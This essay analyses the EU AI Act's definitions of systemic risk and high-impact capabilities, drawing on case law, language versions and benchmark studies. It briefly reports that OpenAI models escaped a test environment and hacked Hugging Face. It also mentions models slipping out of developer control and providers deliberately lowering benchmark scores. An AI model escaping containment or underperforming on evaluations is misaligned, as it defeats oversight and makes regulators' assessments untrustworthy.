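# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act: what the term means and where it comes from

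## The AI Act, general-purpose models and the place of systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns products and services that use AI, such as software that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the large models that run inside many of those products. The chapter's heaviest duties fall on companies whose models are classified as "with systemic risk".

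EU law used the term "systemic risk" before the AI Act. In financial law it refers to dangers that could disrupt the whole financial system, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 uses it for harms on the largest online platforms. In the AI Act it means, roughly, a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products that use those models.

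### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system built on the model GPT-3.5. The model was a very large set of numbers, fixed by training and used to turn one piece of text into another. The system combined the model with the chat window and the other software that let people use it. Another company could put the same model into a different system, such as an assistant that answers customers' emails.

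Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, draw the line in the same place. After screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, they proposed that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. They proposed these definitions because the Act defines "AI system" but not "AI model" on its own. The gap can matter in practice. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but these changed only the system. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have become part of the model, which the disclosures did not change.

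The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* in Article 3(63). The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act. The model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be able to go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. A model that translates, summarises and writes computer code would qualify, but one that can only find tumours on X-rays would not. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

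The duties fall on the model's *provider*, the company or public body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives its model away can also be a provider. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that supplies a model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

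Other businesses often operate between the provider and the public. For example, a software firm might build a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model that it licenses from a large AI developer. An employer then buys the tool and uses it to rank applicants. The *value chain* runs from the developer through the software firm and the employer to the applicants. Article 3 now contains 70 definitions but does not define "value chain", even though the definition of systemic risk depends on the term.

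### High-risk systems and models with systemic risk

"High risk" and "systemic risk" sound like two points on one scale. They belong to different schemes.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, presents the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk for AI systems. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the bottom level covers systems with little or no risk. High-risk systems come just below the bans and are classified by their use. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose in one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide, lists eight such areas, including employment, education, border control and access to essential services such as credit. A system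 in one of these areas can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

This way of sorting works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. Article 51 therefore starts from what the model can do. A model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a certain amount. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. The number of users counts in that judgement, so capability is the main test but not the only one.

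The recruitment tool is a high-risk system because it ranks job applicants, even if the model inside it is small and several years old. The model's status depends on its capabilities, whether or not anyone uses it for recruitment. If the tool runs on one of the leading models, the software firm must meet the high-risk duties for the tool, and the model's developer must meet the systemic-risk duties for the model.

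| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | What the system is for | What the model can do |
| Classification rules | Article 6, Annexes I and III | Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII |
| Main enforcer | National authorities, with exceptions | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | 2 August 2025 |

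Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Openly released models are otherwise exempt from some of the documentation duties, and their providers don't have to appoint an EU representative, but these exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models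 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which texts decide what the term means

A provider that wants to know what "systemic risk" covers has to read several documents, and they do not carry equal weight.

The articles and annexes of the Act are binding law. Because the Act is an EU regulation, they apply directly in every member state without national legislation. Articles 51 and 52 empower the Commission to amend the compute threshold and the designation criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can block such an act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission has no such power over Article 3, which defines systemic risk, so the EU would have to pass a new law to change that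 definition.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, on an unofficial information site, gives the usual rule that recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. They carry more weight than usual here because they give examples of systemic risks, while Article 3(65) gives none.

On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the scope of the duties for providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines are not legislation, and a court can disagree with them, but they show how the Commission reads the Act. Because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V under Article 88, a provider that departs from the guidelines will probably have to defend its reading.

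The Code of Practice, published eight days earlier, on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that stays outside the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The law presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard meets its duties, to the extent that the standard covers them, but signing the Code brings no such presumption. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this in recital 41, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The recital, which is not binding, cites Article 54(2) for the right to rely on a code, apparently in error for Article 55(2), since Article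 54(2) concerns authorised representatives.

Before that amendment, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators removed that option, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

The EU courts have the final say on what the articles mean. When a provider contests a designation or a fine, the courts can annul the Commission's decision if it is based on a misreading of the Act, whatever the guidelines or the Code contain. This division of authority is awkward because the binding definition is a single sentence, while the most practical detail, including the four risks that signatories must always assess, is in a voluntary code.

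### From duties to enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that date. The powers include demanding documents and obtaining access to a model to evaluate it.

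In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) discusses the incident alongside the size of the evaluation unit in Brussels. Thirty-six people may not be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

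The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the regulator, describes the requests from the providers' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He did not consider the document simple, although it was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, so the systemic-risk label made a practical difference from the first round. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, but she did not name the companies. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

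### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. Among other changes to the Act, it postponed the high-risk duties, banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, and gave the AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also provides the underlying model.

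The European Union's amending regulation did not change the AI Act's concept of systemic risk. Its only changes to Article 3 are a rewritten definition of "safety component" and two new definitions of company size. The definitions of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) and systemic risk in Article 3(65), the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52, and the criteria in Annex XIII all keep their 2024 wording. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no insertions or deletions in these provisions or in Article 55. Analyses of these provisions from 2024 and 2025 therefore still discuss the law in force.

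Under the original timetable, the duties for high-risk systems such as the recruitment tool would have applied from 2 August 2026, one year after those for general-purpose models. The postponement widened that gap to more than two years. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare observed that a delay for high-risk systems would not directly affect the Commission's powers over model providers. As a result, the Commission can already fine the developer of a leading model for neglecting systemic risks, while the maker of a recruitment tool has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements.

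The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it defines in one sentence using a word borrowed from other fields. A bank is systemically important because its collapse can bring down other banks. It is less obvious that a model is dangerous in the same sense if it could help one person build a weapon, or if it slips out of its developer's control. What makes a risk "systemic" in the AI Act, and is that the right idea for deciding which models need the strictest rules?

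## The statutory definition, element by element

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single 58-word phrase. The table splits the phrase into conditions, using the English text from the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. A risk must meet every condition, but it can meet the one about causes in either of two ways.

| Words in Article 3(65) | What a provider or regulator has to ask |
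|---|---|
| "a risk" | How likely is harm, and how bad would it be? |
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | Does the danger come from abilities on a par with those of the leading models? |
| "having a significant impact on the Union market" | Would the harm matter to the EU market, and how much? |
| "due to their reach", or due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Does the impact come from wide use, or from damage to one of five protected interests? |
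| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | Could it spread from the model to the businesses and people further down the line? |

The five interests are public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

An invented case shows how the conditions work. A developer sells one of the world's most advanced general-purpose models, and software firms across Europe use it to write whole applications. Whenever a customer asks for a login page, the model adds a password-reset function that derives its secret codes from the time of day. An attacker who knows this can guess the codes and take over any account. About 5,000 products now contain the flaw, including hospital booking systems, payroll services and online shops. Nobody planned the flaw, and no attacker has noticed it yet.

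### Risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Risk analysts often multiply the two, so a 1 percent chance of losing €10 billion equals a 50 percent chance of losing €200 million, because both come to €100 million. The Act doesn't specify how to combine them, so a regulator could treat the rarer, larger loss as the greater risk without departing from the text.

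The Act doesn't define harm. The closest it comes is the list of serious incidents in Article 3(49), which includes deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious damage to property or the environment. That list was written for AI systems, but it suggests what legislators had in mind.

In the coding case, an attacker could steal patient records or divert salaries, so the risk exists even though nobody has exploited the flaw. If all 5,000 products also sent a confirmation code to the user's phone, a guessed reset code would be useless. The probability of harm would then fall close to zero, and the case would not meet this first condition.

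The definition describes a risk "having" a significant impact, and the sensible reading is that this covers the impact the harm would have if it happened. A risk has no impact on a market until the harm occurs, apart from the worry it causes, so a literal reading would let a provider assess nothing until harm occurred. The Act's reference to "reasonably foreseeable" effects supports the broader reading because it includes effects that have not yet happened. The Code of Practice also supports it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market.

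### "Specific to" high-impact capabilities

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Even if they could be measured perfectly, it would be unclear when a risk is "specific" to them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three readings.

On the *category reading*, a kind of risk qualifies only if it exists in the most advanced models and nowhere else. Older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, so this reading would exclude many of the risks people most associate with advanced AI. It would also exclude the coding case, since older models and human programmers write insecure login pages too.

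The *level reading* compares amounts of risk, so a kind of risk that exists in older models can still qualify if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues give the example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older model might offer an attacker some help, but if a leading model offers much more, the risk is specific to the leading model's capabilities. If both offer roughly the same help, the risk is not systemic in the Act's sense, however high it is.

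The *presence reading* is the broadest. It requires only that the risk come from abilities the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Because producing text is such an ability, false statements and discriminatory outputs could qualify, although models of every size produce them.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. Article 3(2) already treats risk as a matter of degree, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the ability to write text were enough on its own. They also cite the Code, which lists narrower capabilities such as offensive cyber skills, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

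The guidelines are stronger evidence than that brief reference suggests. They let a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities. This argument could hardly ever succeed on the presence reading, since every general-purpose language model can write text and would have the capability in question. The experts the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter held a similar view, and in an accompanying statement they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They also urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to those capabilities, so they evidently did not think the matter was settled.

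#### Applying the level reading

Suppose testers give 1,000 login tasks to last year's model and to the new one. The older model writes the flaw 50 times, but programmers check its code line by line and catch 45 of the errors, so five flawed products reach customers. The new model writes the flaw only 30 times, but it is good enough to build and publish the entire application, so nobody checks the code. All 30 flawed products reach customers, six times as many as with the older model.

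On the level reading, this increase could make the risk specific to the new model's capabilities. The developer would object, with some force, that customers' carelessness is not a capability of the model. But the customers stopped checking because the model could do the whole job, and the Code lists the ability to operate autonomously among the sources of systemic risk.

Suppose instead that programmers grow used to AI-written code and stop checking the older model's work as well. All 50 of its flawed products then reach customers, compared with 30 from the new model. The public is in more danger than before, but the risk is no longer specific to the new model's capabilities because the older model is now more dangerous. The condition fails even though the new model has not improved.

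The main weakness of the level reading is that the result depends on which model the regulator uses for comparison. Suppose an older model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a serious attack in a given year and a new one has a 5 in 1,000 chance. The new model clearly stands out. A year later it is the ordinary model, and its successor has a 6 in 1,000 chance. The successor is the most dangerous of the three, but only slightly more dangerous than the model before it. Neither Article 3 nor the guidelines specify whether the Commission should compare it with last year's model or the one from two years ago, and no provision sets how large the difference must be. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model stops counting as one of the most advanced when newer ones appear, although its own risks have not changed.

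The number of users also complicates the comparison. Severity grows with the number of victims, so a leading model with 100 million users may carry far more risk than an obscure older one, even if it is no more dangerous to each user. That extra risk comes from the model's reach, but the definition requires a risk specific to *capabilities*, so a fair comparison has to assume that both models have the same number of users.

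The Code contains a further difficulty, which Hacker and colleagues don't discuss. It lists specificity as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, and separately lists as a "contributing" characteristic that the risk increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier. If "specific" already meant that the risk is markedly higher in more capable models, the contributing characteristic would add little. But the drafters may have intended the two to overlap.

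The level reading is still the best of the three. The category reading excludes risks that Recital 110 plainly covers, such as the spread of illegal or false content, and the presence reading leaves "most advanced" with almost no meaning. But a provider that accepts the level reading can't tell from the Act how big an increase must be to count.

### Significant impact, through reach or through harm

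The Act sets no figure for a "significant" impact, but it names the possible causes, the first of which is "their reach". Grammatically, "their" could refer to the capabilities or to the models. It must mean the models, because Recital 110 uses the phrase "model reach" and counting the users of a capability makes little sense.

Reach is an odd cause of systemic risk because it is not itself a harm. A model that half of Europe's offices use has a large impact on the market even if it works perfectly. Since the definition begins with "a risk", and risk means possible harm, the impact must be harmful. Reach is better understood as a multiplier, because a small fault becomes a large problem when thousands of businesses share it. Hacker and colleagues call this a "single-model" failure, in which one model underlies many applications and the same error turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation.

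The market impact can instead be due to actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to one of the five interests. These interests overlap. An attack on a power station, for example, could affect both safety, which usually means protection from accidents and injury, and public security, which in EU law covers threats to the state and its essential services. "Society as a whole" is broad enough to include harms that fit none of the others. A provider needs to find damage to only one interest, but it must also find an impact on the market, because the words "due to" make the damage a *cause* of that impact.

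Hacker and colleagues do not clearly treat market impact as a separate requirement when they summarise the definition. They count three elements and describe the first as a risk that is significant along some dimension, such as health or fundamental rights. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that "a separate market impact needs to be shown". In the Code, market impact is an essential characteristic in its own right, which is closer to the Act.

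The coding flaw easily meets this condition. It affects 5,000 products, so its reach alone could cause a significant impact, and the hospital systems add a danger to public health. In June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warned of a similar route from software to the wider economy. Frontier models can find weaknesses in software and write new code to exploit them, which the Board said exposes the main operating systems and programs used by almost all organisations to cyberattack (ESRB, 2026). The Board was worried about models that help attackers find flaws, whereas the invented model creates them, but in both cases the damage is large because so many organisations rely on the same software.

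Suppose instead that only one small firm uses the model, to make a booking tool for 40 rowing clubs. The flaw is just as bad, but the worst outcome is that a stranger cancels some boat reservations. Neither the reach nor the harm is large enough to make the impact significant, so the condition isn't met. If that firm made the booking system for every public hospital in a country, the model would have just as few business users, but the impact could be significant because patients might miss urgent treatment.

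### The "Union market"

If attackers read private messages but no company loses money, whether this affects the market depends on what kind of market the definition means.

The *economic reading* limits the term to commercial interests. Its main support is the Act's legal basis, the treaty provisions that give the EU power to pass the law. *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the German version of the Act, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data, and under recital 3 it is the basis only for certain rules about police and biometric systems. The rules for general-purpose models therefore rest on Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to make the internal market work properly. Counting harm to people's rights only when it also disturbs trade would fit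 this basis.

Hacker and colleagues consider that approach outdated and propose what might be called a *constitutional reading*. They argue that law creates the EU market and that fundamental rights are among the rules that hold it together, so large-scale harm to those rights is harm to the market itself. They cite the definition, which lists negative effects on fundamental rights as a source of market impact, and Article 1(1), which makes protecting those rights one of the Act's aims. They also note that the Act regulates many uses of AI that have little to do with commerce.

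Changing one fact in the coding case shows how the two readings differ. Suppose the flaw appears only in thousands of free websites that volunteers run for victims of domestic violence, and attackers read the messages and publish names and addresses. The harm to privacy and safety is severe, but no business loses sales. The case passes on the constitutional reading but probably fails on the economic one, unless the leak makes people afraid to use online services in general.

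The Digital Services Act is also based on Article 114, as Hacker and colleagues point out, but its rules on systemic risk contain no market condition. This weakens the argument from Article 114, because it shows that the article did not require legislators to add one. A provider's lawyer could use the same comparison to argue that legislators knew how to leave the condition out and chose to include it.

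The constitutional reading also conflicts with courts' reluctance to treat part of a law as redundant. If any large-scale harm to fundamental rights automatically counts as a market impact, the words "significant impact on the Union market" add almost nothing to the list of interests.

A more modest reading would avoid this. "Impact on the Union market" could mean that the harm must affect the EU rather than only other parts of the world. The condition would then have a real function, and the leak from the volunteers' websites would meet it. The wording gives this reading some support. In Article 3(9) and (10), "Union market" is the place where companies supply AI systems and models. The German text uses "Unionsmarkt" both in those definitions and in the definition of systemic risk, as reproduced in Ukrow's *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2025). Article 1(1) instead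 has "Binnenmarkt" (internal market), according to the Universität Potsdam's compilation of the German text, *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025). However, recital 111 uses "internal market" when it describes the impact of a model with wide reach, so the drafters may have treated the two terms as interchangeable.

The disagreement matters for harms that are widespread but hard to price, such as discrimination or false information about people. It makes no difference for the largest harms, since an attack that closes hospitals or stops card payments clearly costs businesses money.

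### What has to propagate?

In the last condition, the English words "that can be propagated" could refer to the risk, the impact or the negative effects, because "can be" has the same form in the singular and the plural. In other languages the wording has to show which is meant, and the French and German versions differ.

| Version | Key words | Form | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "that can be propagated" | Singular or plural | The risk, the impact or the effects |
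| French | "pouvant être propagé" | Masculine singular | The risk (*risque*) |
| German | "die sich ... verbreiten können" | Plural | Most naturally the impact (*Auswirkungen*) |

In French, the impact is *incidence*, a feminine noun that would require "propagée", and the effects would require the plural "propagés". The only other masculine singular noun that could fit is *marché*, but a market can't propagate along a value chain. In the German text that Ukrow reproduces, the verb is plural, so its subject can't be the singular *Risiko*. The negative effects (*Folgen*) are also plural, but the clause comes right after the words for significant impact on the market, which suggests that it describes the impact.

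The Code agrees with the German text, since its list of essential characteristics states that "said impact" can spread across the value chain. But this can't settle the question, because the Code is voluntary, officially exists only in English, and gives priority to the Act's definitions in its own glossary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are available in all 24 official languages, but they repeat the definition without explaining this part of it. Hacker and colleagues seem to assume the French meaning. When they quote the definition, they insert an "and" before "that can be propagated", which ties the clause to the risk but does not appear in the official English text.

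All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so neither the French nor the German text prevails automatically. When versions differ, the Court of Justice looks at the law's purpose and general structure. The structure gives the least support to the reading that the negative effects are what must be able to spread, because a risk can qualify through reach alone, and the definition then mentions no separate effects that could spread.

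It is harder to decide whether the risk or the impact must spread. A general-purpose model can, by definition, go into many different products, so most risks would easily meet the condition if the *risk* only had to travel with the model. If the *impact* has to spread, a provider must show how damage in one place reaches others, so the condition would exclude more risks. This favours the German text and the Code, though not decisively.

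The impact or risk must also be able to spread across the "value chain", a term the Act doesn't define. The coding case tests the limits of that term. The 5,000 products contain code that the model wrote, but not the model itself. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as someone whose AI system integrates a model, and most of the software firms would not fit that definition. If the value chain consisted only of such providers and their customers, the flaw would be outside it once a firm copied the code into an ordinary payroll program.

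A wider understanding of the value chain is more convincing. The recitals of the Code's safety chapter include people whom a model is likely to affect among the actors in the chain. Hacker and colleagues contrast this "vertical" spread with the spread of content among a platform's users, and they include services built with general-purpose models as well as those built on top of them. On this view, the flaw passes from the developer through the software firms to hospitals, employers and shops, and finally to the people whose accounts are at risk. Both the risk and the impact spread, so the original case meets the last condition in every language version of the Act.

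On other facts, the German and French texts could lead to different results. Suppose the flaw appears in only one product, because a payment company gives the model unusual instructions that trigger the error. An attack shuts the company down for a week, and thousands of shops can't accept cards. The flaw has not spread to other products, but its impact has reached the shops. The case satisfies the German text but may not satisfy the French. A court could reduce this difference by treating the shops as exposed to the risk from the moment they rely on the company.

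In the reverse case, all 5,000 products contain the flaw, but each attack harms only the firm that made the product. The risk has clearly spread, as the French text requires. Under the German text, the answer depends on whether 5,000 separate losses count as one impact that spreads or as the same loss repeated.

It is difficult to make the condition fail in every version, since an event that harms a whole market will nearly always spread somehow, and the spread would have to happen outside the value chain. Suppose that engineers at a chemical plant use the model to write the remote login for the plant's controls, and the flaw appears nowhere else. An attacker gets in and causes an explosion that kills people and leaves drug makers across Europe short of an ingredient that only this plant produces. The harm to safety is obvious and the impact on the market is large. But the shortage spreads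 through the trade in chemicals, while the AI value chain ends at the plant or, at most, with the people the explosion injures. The last condition therefore fails unless "value chain" covers every business affected by a failure, and Article 3 does not specify how far the term extends.

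## High-impact capabilities

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) depends on the term *high-impact capabilities*, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". Despite the name, Article 3(64) does not require any impact, and only Article 3(65) introduces harm. The ability to write better poetry than any other model would therefore fit the wording of Article 3(64).

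Because the test compares models with each other, the Act does not need a list of abilities or a minimum score. Whenever a better model appears, the standard rises for every other model, including those already on the market.

The word "recorded" limits the comparison to what testers have measured and documented, which may be less than a model can do. *Recital 111*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online copy, says that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after its release. It also calls for benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, that are strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

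Unreleased models probably don't count toward the standard, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research or development. A laboratory could therefore be testing a much stronger model without raising the standard for anyone else.

### Which models, and which abilities?

"Most advanced" could mean the single best model or a leading group. The plural "models" suggests a group, and the single-model reading would implausibly exclude a model almost as capable as the best one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also point to a group, because they equate having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" the most advanced models. They don't specify how large the group is or how far behind the leader a member can be.

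It is also unclear whether a model must match the leaders in one ability or in general. Suppose a model finds software vulnerabilities as well as the leader but is two years behind at everything else. If one ability is enough, this model qualifies, and so might dozens of others with a single strength. If a model must match the leaders at everything, almost none will qualify, because even close rivals have different strengths. An overall comparison is more workable, and Recital 111 supports it by saying that measures should predict generality, but an overall score could hide the skill at finding vulnerabilities that makes the model in this example dangerous.

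These questions matter in practice when a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 34 of the guidelines allows this argument even for a model that is still in training, but the provider has to supply the evidence.

Under paragraph 35, the provider should send as evidence whatever it knows at the time about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also "strongly" advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools the model is expected to use and the amount of text it can handle at once.

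Forecasts matter because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. The Commission then asks whether the model is among the most advanced *at the time of notification*. A provider might therefore have to compare the expected capabilities of an unfinished model with those of rival models that will be out of date when training ends.

### A proposed way to measure capability

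In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts to help put these rules into practice. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), sets out a way to calculate whether a model meets the definition in Article 3(64).

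The first step is to choose a varied set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, publicly available and affordable, with a suggested limit of about $1,000 per run. It must also still separate the best models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the top three were within one percentage point of the maximum score.

They suggested six benchmarks and used four of them to try the method on 33 models. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPQA-diamond has hard science questions, MATH-level-5 has difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

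The second step is to combine the results. Hobbhahn and colleagues first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its spread. They then used *principal components analysis*, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one combination can capture much of the difference between them. The first combination accounted for 69 percent of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. The formula takes each benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then adds the results and subtracts 5.25.

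The last step is to choose a reference model, whose score becomes the cut-off. For the example they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Five of the 33 models show how the method works:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
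| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The study also proposes testing in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next stage would set minimum scores for science and mathematics. The percentages are illustrative. In the study's sample, 19 of the 33 models would have needed no tests after the first stage, and neither stage would have removed a model that the full formula puts at or above the cut-off.

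#### What the method leaves open

The method can rank models, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking "most advanced" extends. That choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities if the cut-off is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is o1-preview, another OpenAI model in the sample. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary, suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025, and leave the decision to the regulator.

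The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of typically 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark results, only about nine of the 528 pairs of models changed order. But a single place in the ranking matters to a provider whose model is near the cut-off. Mistral Large would have reached GPT-4o's score with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, which is less than the smallest error they tested. Ordinary variation between test runs could therefore decide whether a provider has additional legal duties.

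DeepSeek-R1's result shows a different weakness. It was one of the strongest openly available models of early 2025, yet it came third from last because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues identify this as a fault in their test and describe the whole exercise as a proof of concept. But a provider that wanted a low score could create the same fault on purpose. They propose detailed test instructions, and the regulator's result would count if it were much better than the provider's and came from the methods the provider claimed to have used.

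Hobbhahn and colleagues also note that the meaning of the combined score is not fully established, and that the result depends on which models and benchmarks are included. A set of mathematics tests would not measure general ability, and a coding test would reveal little about dangerous knowledge of biology. They leave open whether their method is suitable for legal classification.

### How fast the standard moves

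Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. Results from 2026 suggest that even this could be too slow.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark made up of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. Humans could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. The scores on the standard setup then rose as follows:

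| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The July figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figure from Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

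In March the benchmark was too hard to separate the leading models from weaker ones. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent with a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, so the benchmark could hardly measure further progress on that setup. This change took about as long as the time between two of the proposed revisions.

The two September scores also make it hard to know which capability testers have "recorded". A rival model that scored 65 percent on the standard setup would exceed GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 percent but fall far short of its 99.9 percent. OpenAI had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The standard setup treats all providers alike, but the other is closer to what customers can get from the model, which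 seems more relevant to a law about risk.

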